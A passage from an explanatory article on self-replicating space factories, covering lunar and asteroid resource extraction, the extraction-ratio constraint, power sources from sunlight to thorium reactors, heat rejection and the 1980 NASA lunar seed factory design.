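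The process circulates 0.75 kilograms of carbon for each kilogram of oxygen it produces. If it extracts a tenth of the soil's mass as oxygen, each kilogram of oxygen requires 10 kilograms of soil, which contain about 1 gram of carbon. The plant can therefore replace lost carbon from the soil it processes only if it loses less than about 0.13 per cent of the circulating carbon on each pass. In 2023, NASA engineers at Johnson Space Center ran this kind of reactor in a vacuum chamber, using simulated soil and a laser in place of concentrated sunlight, and detected carbon monoxide. The test showed that the reaction works in a vacuum, but not that carbon losses can be kept below this limit for years.

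Hydrogen reduction is more forgiving. It works mainly on ilmenite, an iron-titanium oxide common in the maria:

FeTiO₃ + H₂ → Fe + TiO₂ + H₂O

Splitting the water returns the hydrogen, and the soil could replace small losses, although Tomaswick objects that both the initial hydrogen and the replacements would have to come from Earth. Soil with 10 per cent ilmenite yields about 1 kilogram of oxygen and 3.5 kilograms of iron per 100 kilograms. The same 100 kilograms contains around 5 grams of hydrogen, most of it from the solar wind. The loop circulates 126 grams of hydrogen per kilogram of oxygen, so the soil could cover losses of up to 4 per cent per pass. Most of the 30 kilowatt-hours goes into heating 100 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of oxygen. Separating the ilmenite from the soil first would save much of that energy.

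Almost every test uses simulated soil because real lunar soil is scarce. Chang'e-5 and Chang'e-6 together returned less than 4 kilograms. Space Daily's *Researchers extracted water directly from lunar soil in July 2025* (2026) describes one exception, in which researchers used concentrated light to release water from Chang'e-5 soil and fed the water into further reactions. In another, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in 2024 that heated Chang'e-5 soil gave off 51 to 76 grams of water per kilogram. At least 5.7 grams of that would be hydrogen, about a hundred times what lunar soil usually contains, so the result needs an explanation before anyone bases factory plans on it.

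Some methods avoid reagents by using more heat. Space Settlement Progress' *Extraction of oxygen from lunar regolith using solar pyrolysis* (2026) counts over twenty proposed ways to extract oxygen, most of which need imported consumables. It favours using sunlight to heat soil in a vacuum until the oxides break down.

Metallic asteroids need different chemistry because their metal is already in metallic form. In carbonyl refining, carbon monoxide reacts with nickel at 55 °C and ordinary pressure to form a gas. Iron does the same at 175 °C and 100 times atmospheric pressure, and cobalt at conditions in between. The refiner separates the gases by distillation, then heats each one until it breaks down into metal and carbon monoxide, which is recovered. Ellery expects the metal to be more than 99 per cent pure. Companies have refined nickel this way for over a century, but only from ores on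 Earth.

To turn a kilogram of iron into a gas, the refinery combines it with 2.5 kilograms of carbon monoxide. If 1 per cent of the carbon monoxide escapes, the refinery loses 11 grams of carbon. A quarter of a kilogram of rock from the asteroid Bennu contains enough carbon to replace that, while on the Moon it would take more than 100 kilograms of soil.

### The scarcest element sets the pace

A shortage of one element, such as copper, can slow a whole factory. At a concentration of 10 parts per million, one kilogram of copper requires 100 tonnes of regolith even with perfect recovery. Just melting that much rock would take about 60,000 kilowatt-hours.

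Freitas and Zachary (1981) turned this into a general measure, the extraction ratio. For each element n,

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ),

where Oₙ is the element's share of the finished factory, Iₙ its share of the soil, and Eₙ the fraction that the plant recovers. If the plant extracts every element from the same batch of soil, the largest Rₙ decides how much soil it has to process. For a factory that is 2 per cent copper, with 93 per cent recovery, the ratio for copper is 0.02 / (0.93 × 0.00001), or about 2,150. Every kilogram of new factory then needs 2,150 kilograms of soil, however plentiful everything else is.

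If a factory needs R kilograms of soil to make each kilogram of a copy, and can process q times its own mass of soil each year, gathering the material for one copy takes R/q years. Freitas and Zachary calculated R for three lists of ingredients. It was 45 for their lunar factory, which was designed around 18 elements, 1,631 for a list of 28 elements based on American consumption, and 2,984 for a list of 84 elements. With an R of 45, a 100-tonne seed factory has to process 4,500 tonnes of soil to copy itself in a year. With the same diggers and furnaces, a copy would take 36 years if R were 1,631 and 66 years if it were 2,984.

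These figures are probably optimistic for the long lists. Freitas and Zachary assumed 93 per cent recovery of every element "for simplicity", but no mine on Earth recovers copper from rock that contains only 10 parts per million. The calculation should also count any reagent the plant loses as an extra ingredient of the factory.

One way to reduce the digging is to import the scarce elements. In all three cases, Freitas and Zachary found that a ratio between 2 and 14 was enough for more than 90 per cent closure, because a few rare ingredients account for most of the digging. The 2 per cent copper factory would need 2 tonnes of copper from Earth for every 100-tonne copy. Shipping this copper is cheap for the first few copies, but the shipments, like those of any imported part, have to grow as fast as the factories do.

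The other way is to stop using the scarce element. Aluminium conducts about 61 per cent as well as copper but is less than a third as dense, so an aluminium wire with the same resistance is thicker but weighs half as much. Half a kilogram of aluminium can replace a kilogram of copper wire, and about 9 kilograms of Chang'e-5 soil contain that much aluminium, compared with the 100 tonnes needed for the copper. The thicker wire makes motors bulkier, but this is a minor drawback. If the factory can cut its copper to 0.02 per cent, the ratio for copper falls from 2,150 to about 22, and another element becomes the limit.

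Ellery applies the same idea to plastics. Silicone is about a third carbon by mass, compared with 86 per cent for polyethylene, and porcelain can replace plastic as the insulator on some power lines. Substitution doesn't always remove the shortage, though. Ellery's recipe for silicone uses hydrogen chloride, so the factory still needs chlorine as a reagent and must not lose it.

### Digging, dust and weight

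The ratio also determines how large a mine the factory needs. The 100-tonne seed must dig about 12 tonnes a day, a few truckloads, if the ratio is 45, but nearly 600 tonnes a day if it is 2,150, the ratio for copper.

A digger's traction depends on its weight, which on the Moon is a sixth of what it is on Earth. The force needed to cut the soil falls less, because the soil still sticks together. Ellery (2018), in *The Machine to End All Machines*, proposes a tracked rover of about 10 tonnes, with a bucket wheel that takes many small bites instead of one big one and a drill to reach buried material. Blasting hard rock on the Moon would take about 0.12 kilograms of explosive per cubic metre, and ordinary explosives need nitrogen, which is also scarce there. Ellery prefers to break rock mechanically, and a sudden electrical discharge can also crack it.

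Objects weigh almost nothing on small asteroids. A one-tonne machine on Bennu would weigh about as much as a 9-gram coin does on Earth, based on the mass and diameter Jensen lists for the asteroid. Pushing down with a shovel would throw the machine into space. Anchoring it would also be difficult, because Bennu is a loose heap of rubble. When OSIRIS-REx touched the surface to collect a sample, its arm sank in by about half a metre. Powders don't settle in hoppers there, and metal doesn't sink to the bottom of a melt, so much of the plant would have to spin to replace gravity. This is one reason Ellery prefers the Moon as a base. *Space Mining's Big Test May Not Be on an Asteroid at All* (Osama, 2026) summarises a review that reached a similar judgement, finding that lunar processing is considerably more mature and that asteroid mining is still largely a concept.

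Lunar dust will wear the machines out. Without wind or water to round them off, the grains stay sharp, and on the Apollo missions they scratched visors, jammed fittings and damaged seals within days. A factory's bearings and hatches would be exposed to the dust for years. Worn hatches shorten the life of the machine and let reagents escape every time a batch goes in or out. Magnets can remove some of the fine dust because it contains tiny particles of iron.

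### Combining the Moon and the asteroids

The Moon has large amounts of aluminium, silicon and titanium, and the asteroids have carbon, nitrogen and nickel. Moving material between them takes fuel and time. A cargo leaving the middle of the main asteroid belt, 2.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, must change its speed by about 4.8 kilometres per second to reach the Moon on the path that uses the least fuel. It coasts for 15 months and then must change its speed by another 6.6 kilometres per second to land, because the Moon has no air to slow it.

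The rocket equation gives the ratio of starting mass to delivered mass as e^(Δv/u), where Δv is the total change in speed and u is the exhaust speed. For a hydrogen-oxygen rocket with u = 4.4 kilometres per second, the ratio is about 13, so delivering each tonne takes 12 tonnes of propellant, before counting tanks and engines. Making that propellant from rock that is 9 per cent water requires processing about 140 tonnes of rock. Even so, obtaining a tonne of carbon from the belt requires processing only about 160 tonnes of rock, including the rock for propellant, compared with 10,000 tonnes of soil on the Moon.

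The delay is harder to overcome. A factory that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2.4 while its carbon is in transit, so each shipment has to be sized for the factory that will exist when it arrives. Delivering a tonne of material from the most accessible near-Earth asteroids takes only about a tonne of propellant, but good launch dates are rare because these asteroids' orbits are so similar to Earth's. Bennu lines up with Earth about once every six years.

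Some asteroid material is already on the Moon. Ellery estimates that meteoritic material makes up 1 per cent of lunar regolith on average. Ellery hopes to find richer remains buried in impact basins, but nobody has yet confirmed a deposit that could be mined.

### How much there is

The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 billion billion tonnes, and the Moon about thirty times that. People extract roughly 100 billion tonnes of material a year from the Earth. The asteroid Bennu, which is less than half a kilometre across, contains more than 3 million tonnes of carbon. Even copper is abundant in total on the Moon, where the top metre of the surface holds about 600 million tonnes, some 26 years of world mine production. A 100-tonne seed would have to double 39 times before its descendants weighed as much as that top metre.

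The supply would therefore last through dozens of doublings, and the limit is how fast machines can process it. If NASA's reactor could run a 25-kilogram batch every three days without a break, it would process 3 tonnes of soil a year. The 100-tonne seed, with its ratio of 45, needs to process 3 tonnes every six hours.

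## Energy from sunlight and from planetary heat

According to Ellery's comparison of lunar replicator designs, NASA's engineers planned to power their 100-tonne lunar seed with a canopy of solar cells supplying 2 megawatts. In 2025 Ellery assumed the same power for a factory of only 20 tonnes. Nobody has run either factory, and the fivefold difference in power per tonne shows how uncertain the demand is. Still, 2 megawatts is a convenient amount for comparing energy sources. Sunlight and planetary heat both flow through a surface, so both can be measured in watts per square metre.

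### Sunlight and the lunar night

Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun. If d is the distance in multiples of Earth's, a panel that faces the Sun receives

S = 1,361 / d² watts per square metre.

Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre at the Moon and 187 in the middle of the asteroid belt, 2.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. A panel lying flat on the Moon's equator is in darkness half the time and in slanting light for much of the rest, so it receives an average of 1,361/π, or 433 watts per square metre. An array floating beside an asteroid can face the Sun all the time. With cells of 15 per cent efficiency, generating an average of 2 megawatts takes 31,000 square metres on the lunar equator and 71,000 in the belt. The belt array is only 2.3 times as large, although the sunlight there is about a seventh as strong, and it needs no energy storage.

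On the Moon, energy storage is the main difficulty. The night lasts about 354 hours, so a factory drawing 2 megawatts would use 708 megawatt-hours before sunrise. The masses below are rough estimates that assume present-day batteries, flywheels of strong steel, and soil that cools by 500 K while an engine turns a quarter of the released heat into electricity.

| Store | Electricity per kilogram | Mass for one night | Main difficulty |
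|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion batteries | 0.2 kWh | 3,500 tonnes | lithium is scarce |
| Hydrogen-oxygen fuel cells | 2.2 kWh per kg of water | 320 tonnes of water, plus tanks | 36 tonnes of hydrogen |
| Hot soil with a heat engine | 0.035 kWh | 20,000 tonnes | engine, pipes and insulation |
| Steel flywheels | 0.02 kWh | 35,000 tonnes | bearings |

Even the lightest energy store weighs three times as much as NASA's whole seed. Its hydrogen would have to come from 720,000 tonnes of ordinary lunar soil, or from polar ice. Ellery's 2018 design uses flywheels, which a factory could make from lunar iron, but flywheels suit short gaps in supply much better than a two-week night.

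A lunar factory could shut down at night, but that would halve the output of every digger and furnace, and the furnaces would have to warm up again each morning. The reactor that NASA tested at Kennedy Space Center needed two days of heating, about a seventh of the lunar daylight period.

Another option is to build near a pole, where the Sun circles close to the horizon. A few high ridges there are sunlit for more than 80 per cent of the year, and their longest nights last days instead of weeks. These ridges would suit a seed well, but they are small. Since the light comes in sideways, panels have to stand upright, and they shade whatever is behind them. A row of panels 20 metres high along 5 kilometres of ridge would produce about 20 megawatts at best, enough for ten factories. A population that started with one factory would run out of room on the ridge during its fourth doubling.

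Later factories could share solar power by wire. A circle around the Moon at 80 degrees latitude is only 1,900 kilometres long, so a 950-kilometre line would connect a sunlit array to a factory in darkness on the opposite side. Two aluminium conductors, each one square centimetre in cross-section, would weigh about 510 tonnes. At 500 kilovolts they could deliver nearly 50 megawatts and lose about a tenth of it as heat. The line would be far too much equipment for a single factory, but reasonable for a few dozen.

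### Solar cells made from soil

Lunar soil contains most of what a solar panel needs, including silicon for the cell, glass to cover it and aluminium for the contacts. Blue Origin's purified silicon is good enough for cells, though a lunar factory would also need small amounts of other elements to give the silicon its electrical properties. In 2025 a group led by Felix Lang at the University of Potsdam made cells from perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, on glass melted from simulated lunar soil. Their efficiency was about 10 per cent, compared with 20 per cent or more for commercial silicon panels on Earth. The glass makes up nearly all the weight, so a factory would import only the thin perovskite layer. Any panel on the Moon would lose some of its output in the heat of noon. Silicon loses about 0.4 per cent of its output per degree, so a panel at 100 °C produces almost a third less than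 in a test at 25 °C.

Ellery's 2018 design uses thermionic converters instead of semiconductor cells. Large lenses focus sunlight on a metal plate, heating it until electrons escape and cross to a cooler plate, which drives a current. These converters are much easier to make than silicon cells. However, according to Shubov's proposal for a human-supervised space factory, *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), they usually turn only 5 to 10 per cent of the heat into electricity.

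For a growing factory, efficiency matters less than the energy payback time, which is how long a panel takes to generate the energy that went into making it. If making one square metre takes E kilowatt-hours, the average sunlight is S watts per square metre and the efficiency is η, the payback time in hours is

t = 1,000 × E / (η × S).

No one has measured E for a panel made from real lunar soil. Silicon panels on Earth take several hundred kilowatt-hours per square metre to make. If E is 500 and the efficiency is 10 per cent, a panel would generate the energy used to make it in 16 months lying flat on the lunar equator, in about six months turning with the Sun on a polar ridge, and in three years in the asteroid belt. These times are lower limits for a whole factory, because its diggers, furnaces and robots also use power.

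Much of a factory's energy can be heat instead of electricity. Mirrors can melt soil by focusing sunlight on it, and they can deliver nearly 90 per cent of the light that hits them. In the asteroid belt, 7.3 square metres of mirror collect as much sunlight as one square metre does at the Moon. If made of aluminium foil a hundredth of a millimetre thick, that mirror would weigh about 200 grams, and its frame could also be very light because there is almost no gravity. Electrolysis and motors would still need electricity.

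### Heat from inside the Moon

A planet's interior is hot because of heat left over from its formation and because uranium, thorium and potassium in the rock decay. Some moons also get heat from tides, as a giant planet repeatedly squeezes and stretches them. The power that reaches the surface is the heat flow, q. Geophysicists find it by measuring how quickly the temperature T rises with depth z and how well the ground conducts heat, k:

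q = k × dT/dz.

In the early 1970s, Apollo astronauts measured a lunar heat flow of about 0.021 watts per square metre at the Apollo 15 site and 0.016 at the Apollo 17 site. *Mercury, Moon, Mars* (2019), a review of how rocky bodies cool, notes that two sites are too few to give an average for the whole Moon.

A third measurement came in March 2025, when the Blue Ghost lander carried the LISTER probe to Mare Crisium, a lava plain far from the Apollo sites. A jet of nitrogen blew soil out of the way while a motor pushed a thin steel tube down the hole. At eight depths the probe pressed a needle into the soil, heated it for half an hour with a twentieth of a watt, and recorded how its temperature rose and fell. The team wanted to get well below one metre, where the Sun's daily heating fades, but the probe met dense, rocky soil and stopped at 98 centimetres. The team therefore has to use a computer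 model to separate the Moon's own heat from the Sun's. *First robotic attempt to measure heat flow of the Moon* (Nagihara, Zacny and colleagues, 2026) gives an early result of 0.013 to 0.014 watts per square metre, but the team was still working out its uncertainty.

The table below gives sunlight as a quarter of the full flux, because that is the average over a sphere's whole surface, day and night.

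| Body | Internal heat (W/m²) | Average sunlight (W/m²) | Total internal heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.09 | 340 | 46 terawatts |
| Moon | about 0.018 | 340 | 0.7 terawatts |
| Mars | 0.019, modelled | 147 | 2.75 terawatts |
| Io | 2.4 | 13 | about 100 terawatts |
| Enceladus | up to 0.07 | 3.7 | up to 0.054 terawatts |
| Bennu | 0.0000003 | 270 | a quarter of a watt |

On the Moon, sunlight is about 19,000 times stronger than the heat from the interior. The interior releases 0.018 watts per square metre, or 0.7 terawatts over the entire Moon. That is less than a quarter of the world's electricity consumption, which Ellery puts at 3.2 terawatts.

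The heat is also deep. If rock conducts 2 watts per metre per kelvin, the temperature rises by 0.018/2 = 0.009 K per metre, or 9 K per kilometre. Reaching rock 200 K hotter than the surface takes a well 22 kilometres deep, and the deepest hole on Earth is just over 12. The well may not need to be quite that deep, because fractured rock near the surface conducts heat poorly, so the temperature rises faster there. If the top 2 kilometres conducted only 0.5 watts per metre per kelvin, the well would need to be 16 kilometres deep.

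No engine can turn all of this heat into electricity. The Carnot limit gives the largest fraction that any engine can convert:

η = 1 − T_cold / T_hot,

with both temperatures in kelvin. Rock a few metres below the lunar equator is at about 250 K, so the bottom of the well would be at 450 K, and the limit is 44 per cent. Even a perfect engine would have to collect all the heat rising through 250 square kilometres of the Moon to supply 2 megawatts steadily.

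Geothermal plants on Earth use heat already stored in the rock, so they are not limited by the slow natural flow. One cubic kilometre of rock that cools by 100 K releases about 3 × 10¹⁷ joules. Extracted over twenty years, that is 475 megawatts of heat, or perhaps 70 megawatts of electricity, enough for 35 factories. The natural flow through the same square kilometre is only 18 kilowatts and would take half a million years to warm the rock again, so stored heat is a large but exhaustible resource.

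Extracting the heat requires circulating water or another fluid through cracks in the rock. The deep lunar crust has no water, and any that a factory pumped down could leak away. A sealed pipe would not leak, but it would collect only the heat that the rock conducts to it, about 280 watts per metre of pipe after a year if the pipe is 100 K cooler than its surroundings. Supplying 2 megawatts of electricity would take roughly 50 kilometres of this pipe, all of it at the bottom of wells 22 kilometres deep.

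*Geothermal Energy on Solar System Bodies* (Wisian, 2022) suggests a much easier lunar project, putting thermoelectric generators on the rims of polar craters, where the sunlit side is about 150 °C warmer than the side in permanent shadow. This could well work, but it's a form of solar power because the Sun supplies the heat.

### Why asteroids have none

Small asteroids lost the heat of their formation long ago. A body's cooling time rises with the square of its size, and an asteroid a few hundred metres across cools in well under a million years, even if it is loose rubble. Radioactive elements still produce a little heat, roughly 3.5 trillionths of a watt per kilogram in carbon-rich rock. That adds up to about a quarter of a watt for the 73-million-tonne asteroid Bennu, which intercepts around 200 million watts of sunlight.

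A larger asteroid has more rock beneath each square metre of surface, so the heat flow through each square metre rises in proportion to the radius. But even Ceres, the largest body in the belt at over 900 kilometres across, would give off only about 0.001 watts per square metre. No asteroid gets useful tidal heat either, because none orbits a giant planet. Replicators in the asteroid belt therefore could not run on planetary heat.

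### Mars, Enceladus and Io

Nobody has measured the heat flow of Mars. NASA's InSight lander carried a self-hammering probe designed to do so from a depth of up to 5 metres, but it got no deeper than about 40 centimetres. *The InSight HP3 mole on Mars* (2021) describes the attempts. The best estimates still come from models. For example, *Present-day heat flow model of Mars* (Parro, Jiménez-Díaz and colleagues, 2017) gives a range of 0.014 to 0.025 watts per square metre, with an average of 0.019. *Earth and Mars* (2020) converts this average to 2.75 terawatts for the planet, almost all of it from radioactive decay. A well in solid rock would have to be nearly as deep as one on the Moon.

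The case for Martian geothermal power depends on places that are warmer than average. Gardner, Birdwell and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Martian geothermal and liquid water potential with basin modeling*, simulated temperatures in sediment-filled craters. They concluded that usable reservoirs probably exist and may be within reach of future missions. Heat flow and surface temperature affected their results most, so a reliable measurement could strengthen or weaken the conclusion. Sediment helps because it conducts heat poorly. If its conductivity is 1 watt per metre per kelvin, the ground warms by 19 K per kilometre of depth, and with a surface temperature of 210 K, ice melts about 3.3 kilometres down.

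Water at that temperature would hardly drive an engine. But a permanent settlement of the kind Fogg considered needs warmth and liquid water as well as electricity, and it could draw heat directly from lukewarm rock, without the Carnot loss. Martian heat is therefore more useful to settlers than to a replicator, which mostly needs electricity and very hot furnaces.

Enceladus, where Dyson imagined machines running on faint sunlight, has an ocean under its ice. Until recently, researchers had directly measured heat escaping only at its south pole. Miles, Howett and colleagues (2025), in *Endogenic heat at Enceladus’ north pole*, compared winter and summer observations by the Cassini spacecraft and found the north pole about 7 K warmer in winter than sunlight alone could explain. An extra 0.046 watts per square metre from below would explain the difference and implies ice 20 to 23 kilometres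 thick. They estimate that the whole moon gives off at most 54 gigawatts of internal heat. If power plants could capture all of that heat and convert half of it to electricity, they could supply 13,500 factories using 2 megawatts each. Starting from a single factory, reaching that number would take about 14 doublings.

Enceladus also has heat stored in its ocean. A cubic kilometre of the water would release about 3 × 10¹⁷ joules as it froze, the same as the lunar rock above. Wisian estimates that wells on icy bodies like this could each produce megawatts from the temperature difference between the ocean and the surface. The wells may be easier to make than their depth suggests. In principle, melting a hole 20 centimetres wide through 20 kilometres of ice takes less than 100 megawatt-hours, although heat would leak into the surrounding ice and the hole would keep freezing shut.

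Jupiter's moon Io is by far the best place to draw on planetary heat. It gives off around 100 terawatts, five times the power that humanity uses, and much of this comes out at volcanic centres. *Widespread occurrence of lava lakes on Io observed from Juno* (Mura, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) identified at least 40 lava lakes, 10 to 100 kilometres across. Some have crusts only 5 to 10 metres thick, so a pipe of that length would reach molten rock.

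The lakes may be more powerful than astronomers thought. Mura, Lopes and colleagues (2026) found in *Lava Lakes on Io* that earlier estimates relied on infrared wavelengths at which a lake's narrow, hot rim gives off most of the light. Most of the power comes from the wide, cool crust, and including it raises the estimated output of many lakes by up to a factor of ten. The crust of one lake, P63, covers 520 square kilometres at about 230 K. It gives off 160 watts per square metre, nearly as much as a panel receives from the Sun in the asteroid belt. Mura and colleagues do not conclude that Io's total output is ten times higher, because not all its volcanoes are lava lakes and the largest lake, Loki, is already well measured.

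An engineer would worry more about their estimate, based on the crust temperatures, that fresh lava resurfaces a typical lake every eight to ten years. If this happens at random, with an average interval of eight years, a power plant on the crust has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting eight years. A plant on the shore would be safer, but Jupiter's radiation belts would still be very hard on its electronics. Io is also far from the Moon and the asteroids, where the scenario's factories are supposed to grow.

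### Getting rid of heat

Nearly all the energy a factory uses ends up as heat. Factories on Earth lose it to air and water, but in a vacuum it can leave only as radiation. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power P that a radiator of area A emits at temperature T:

P = ε σ A T⁴,

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴ and ε, the emissivity, is about 0.9 for a good radiator. The areas below are for one megawatt, with the radiator emitting from one side into dark sky. A panel that emits from both sides needs half as much.

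| Radiator temperature | Power per square metre | Area for 1 megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 150 K (−123 °C) | 26 W | 38,700 m² |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 413 W | 2,420 m² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 1,310 W | 766 m² |
| 600 K (327 °C) | 6,610 W | 151 m² |
| 900 K (627 °C) | 33,500 W | 30 m² |

Furnaces can lose their heat through small, hot radiators. Motors and computer chips have to stay near room temperature, so their radiators must be large, and on the Moon sunlight also heats them. At noon, a horizontal radiator at 300 K that absorbs a tenth of the sunlight takes in 136 watts per square metre and gives off 413. If dust raises the absorbed share to three tenths, the radiator takes in 408 and provides almost no cooling, so the dust has to be removed.

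Power plants face a trade-off, because a colder radiator makes the engine more efficient but has to be much larger. On Enceladus, an engine working between the ocean at 270 K and a radiator at 150 K has a Carnot limit of 44 per cent. If it achieves half of that, producing 2 megawatts of electricity leaves 7 megawatts of waste heat, which requires 270,000 square metres of radiator. Solar panels for the same output would cover about 900,000 square metres. Planetary heat therefore needs about 30 per cent of the area, a much smaller advantage than one would expect from "megawatts per well". The plant could use a smaller radiator if it released some of its heat into the surrounding ice.

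On Io, generating electricity from lava would take far less area than generating it from sunlight. If lava heats an engine to 1,100 K and its radiator runs at 600 K, an engine operating at half the Carnot limit would need about 1,000 square metres of radiator to produce 2 megawatts of electricity. A solar array would need 265,000 square metres to produce the same amount.

Radiators add weight as well as area. Shubov cites radiator masses of 2.5 to 4 kilograms per kilowatt of waste heat at 520 to 670 °C. A turbine that converts a seventh of its heat into electricity has to reject six kilowatts of heat for every kilowatt of electricity it delivers. For 2 megawatts of electricity, the radiators would weigh 30 to 48 tonnes, more than the 20-tonne factory that Ellery would run on that power.

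### Fission from lunar rock

Ellery now favours nuclear reactors built from lunar materials, because they would run day and night without energy storage. His model is the Magnox reactor, an early British type that ran on natural uranium. Magnesium alloy encases the fuel, the graphite around it slows the neutrons, and carbon dioxide carries the heat away. The design is fairly inefficient, but it runs below 450 °C and needs few exotic alloys. The factory would bury the reactor for shielding and put the radiators on the surface.

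Uranium averages only about 0.3 grams per tonne of lunar soil, so Ellery turns to thorium, which averages 1 to 2 grams and exceeds 7 in some places on the near side. The Blue Ghost result suggests that thorium may also be more widespread below the surface than scientists had thought. Thorium can't sustain a chain reaction, but a thorium-232 nucleus that absorbs a neutron then decays in two steps to uranium-233, which can.

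At 30 per cent efficiency, a 2-megawatt plant would burn only about 2.6 kilograms of thorium a year, the amount in roughly 500 tonnes of soil containing 5 grams per tonne. Ellery calculates that 1.5 million factories would use almost 4,000 tonnes a year, compared with about ten trillion tonnes in the lunar crust.

Building the reactors would be much harder than fueling them. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 and fueled with natural uranium, needed more than 300 tonnes of graphite just to keep a chain reaction going. At 100 grams of carbon per tonne of lunar soil, 300 tonnes of graphite would take all the carbon in 3 million tonnes of soil. NASA's seed factory was to process 4,500 tonnes a year. About 6,500 tonnes of rock from carbon-rich asteroids could supply the same amount of carbon. A reactor with concentrated fuel needs far less graphite, but the factory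 would have to obtain that fuel.

That fuel is the weakest part of the proposal as a way to power growth. Every new reactor needs a starting load of fissile material, which sustains a chain reaction, before it can turn any thorium into fuel. Ellery puts uranium-235, the fissile kind found in nature, at 0.014 grams per tonne in the Moon's richest ground, so a 50-kilogram load would require 3.6 million tonnes of soil. Otherwise, existing reactors have to produce more fissile material than they use to supply the new ones. The thorium reactor at Shippingport in Pennsylvania ended a five-year run in 1982 with about 1.4 per cent more fissile material than it had at the start. At that rate, the stock would take 250 years to double. Designers of other breeder reactors have aimed for doubling times of one or two decades, but Ellery's factories triple in number every six months.

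Reactors from Earth look more practical for the first factories. *A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction* (2024) gives NASA's specification at the time as 40 kilowatts of electricity from a reactor weighing less than 6 tonnes and running for ten years without maintenance. Fifty of these would supply 2 megawatts and weigh up to 300 tonnes. Larger reactors should weigh less per kilowatt. Shubov cites studies of 5-megawatt space reactors at 16 kilograms per kilowatt, which would make a 2-megawatt plant about 32 tonnes, but those reactors exist only as designs.

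### Which source could support growth, and where

On the Moon, only sunlight can support many doublings. If panels near the equator covered 1 per cent of the Moon's surface and were 10 per cent efficient, they would produce an average of 16 terawatts, most of what humanity uses today. A 2-megawatt factory would have to double 23 times to need that much. The Moon's internal heat could not supply more than 0.3 terawatts, even with perfect engines and wells 22 kilometres deep over the entire surface. The seed factory could start on a polar ridge or with a reactor from Earth. Its descendants would have to spread to lower latitudes and either stop at night or string power lines around the Moon.

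Shubov recommends solar cells for the Moon, concentrated sunlight for Mercury, where sunlight is almost seven times stronger, and nuclear power for Mars and the asteroid belt. Nuclear power is reasonable in the belt if people supply the reactors, as they would in his supervised factory. A replicator there would have difficulty fueling its own reactors, because carbon-rich rock holds only about 0.03 grams of thorium per tonne, a fiftieth of the lunar average. The few kilograms of fuel each factory needs per year would be a very small cargo to import, but every new factory would also need a starting load from Earth.

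That leaves floating arrays and mirrors as the belt's own source of power. The belt has plenty of room for them and no night, but their payback time is three years, more than twice as long as on the lunar equator and about six times as long as on a polar ridge. Moravec's asteroid factories would therefore probably grow more slowly than the same machines on the Moon, even with carbon and nickel nearby.

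## Factory designs and the parts they cannot make

In 1979 a NASA working group estimated how long it would take to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group thought 100 tonnes of ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years, but 100 tonnes of machinery that could also copy itself would finish within 20 years. Robert Frosch, who ran NASA at the time, told an audience in San Francisco that the technology already existed and that engineers could develop such a machine in a decade or so. The next summer he insisted that a NASA study group look into the idea, although its leaders had quietly decided to avoid the subject. Four members broke away and designed a lunar factory that later designers still compare with their own. Frosch's successors at NASA chose not to fund it.

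### The 100-tonne seed

*Feasibility*, the engineering part of the study's report, describes how the factory would start. The seed lands as a package, and its robots unpack it into a disc 120 metres across. They put up a small temporary solar array and three radio beacons that help the mobile robots find their position. Mining robots, modified front loaders, level the ground. Five paving robots then melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Once enough of the floor is ready, the robots move the main computer to its centre, build a roof of solar cells over it, and set up the chemical plant, the workshops and the assembly area.

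From then on, the mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring in the soil. They dump the waste along the inner edge of the pit, so that the floor can later expand over it. The chemical plant extracts the elements, and the workshops turn them into parts, which go to a warehouse. Assembly robots join the parts into larger units and inspect them. Mobile robots carry these units to the rim to build new machinery, or use them for repairs. The factory can also build complete new seeds and send them to other sites.

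| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1 | – |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15–76 | 380–11,000 |
| Making parts | 0.1–20 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, warehouse, transport | 6–7 | 56–76 |
| Main computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar roof | 22 | – |
| **Total** | **63–146** | **470–11,500** |
| **Figure the team adopted** | **100** | **1,700** |

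The team chose 100 tonnes as a trial value rather than deriving it from this table. It did so partly because 100 tonnes was roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and partly because Frosch and others had already used the figure in public. The later estimates for the separate parts total between 63 and 146 tonnes, a range so wide that its consistency with 100 isn't surprising. NASA presented the scenario as a "strawman", an engineering term for a rough proposal that others are meant to criticise.

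The power estimate is even less precise, and its upper end of 11.5 megawatts is too high for the design's solar roof. The roof is a disc 120 metres across and receives 15.4 megawatts of sunlight at noon, so its solar cells would have to be 75 per cent efficient to supply 11.5 megawatts even then. Ordinary cells could supply the adopted 1.7 megawatts, which Ellery's comparison rounds to 2, but this would be enough only if the chemical plant needs much less power than the upper estimate.

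The team also assumed that making a copy would take one "working year". In its growth table, each working year lasts two calendar years, presumably because the factory stops at night. The seed would spend its first working year unpacking, so it would finish its first copy about four years after landing. The number of factories would then double every two years.

### A million parts from four processes

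About 300 manufacturing techniques are in wide use on Earth. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the same report, argues that a growing factory could manage with four. It would cast metal in plaster moulds, deposit thin films of metal from vapour, draw molten rock into insulating fibre, and cut and polish with a laser.

The designers had no list of the seed's parts, so they estimated the workload from the mass of a typical part. Aircraft parts average about 1 kilogram and car parts about half a kilogram. They assumed 0.1 kilograms, which gives a seed of a million parts. If a casting robot can make moulds for 100 parts at a time, it needs 10,000 rounds a year, or one every 52 minutes. That leaves about 30 seconds to shape each mould. The designers thought this was feasible, since most parts would be simple or have a ready-made pattern.

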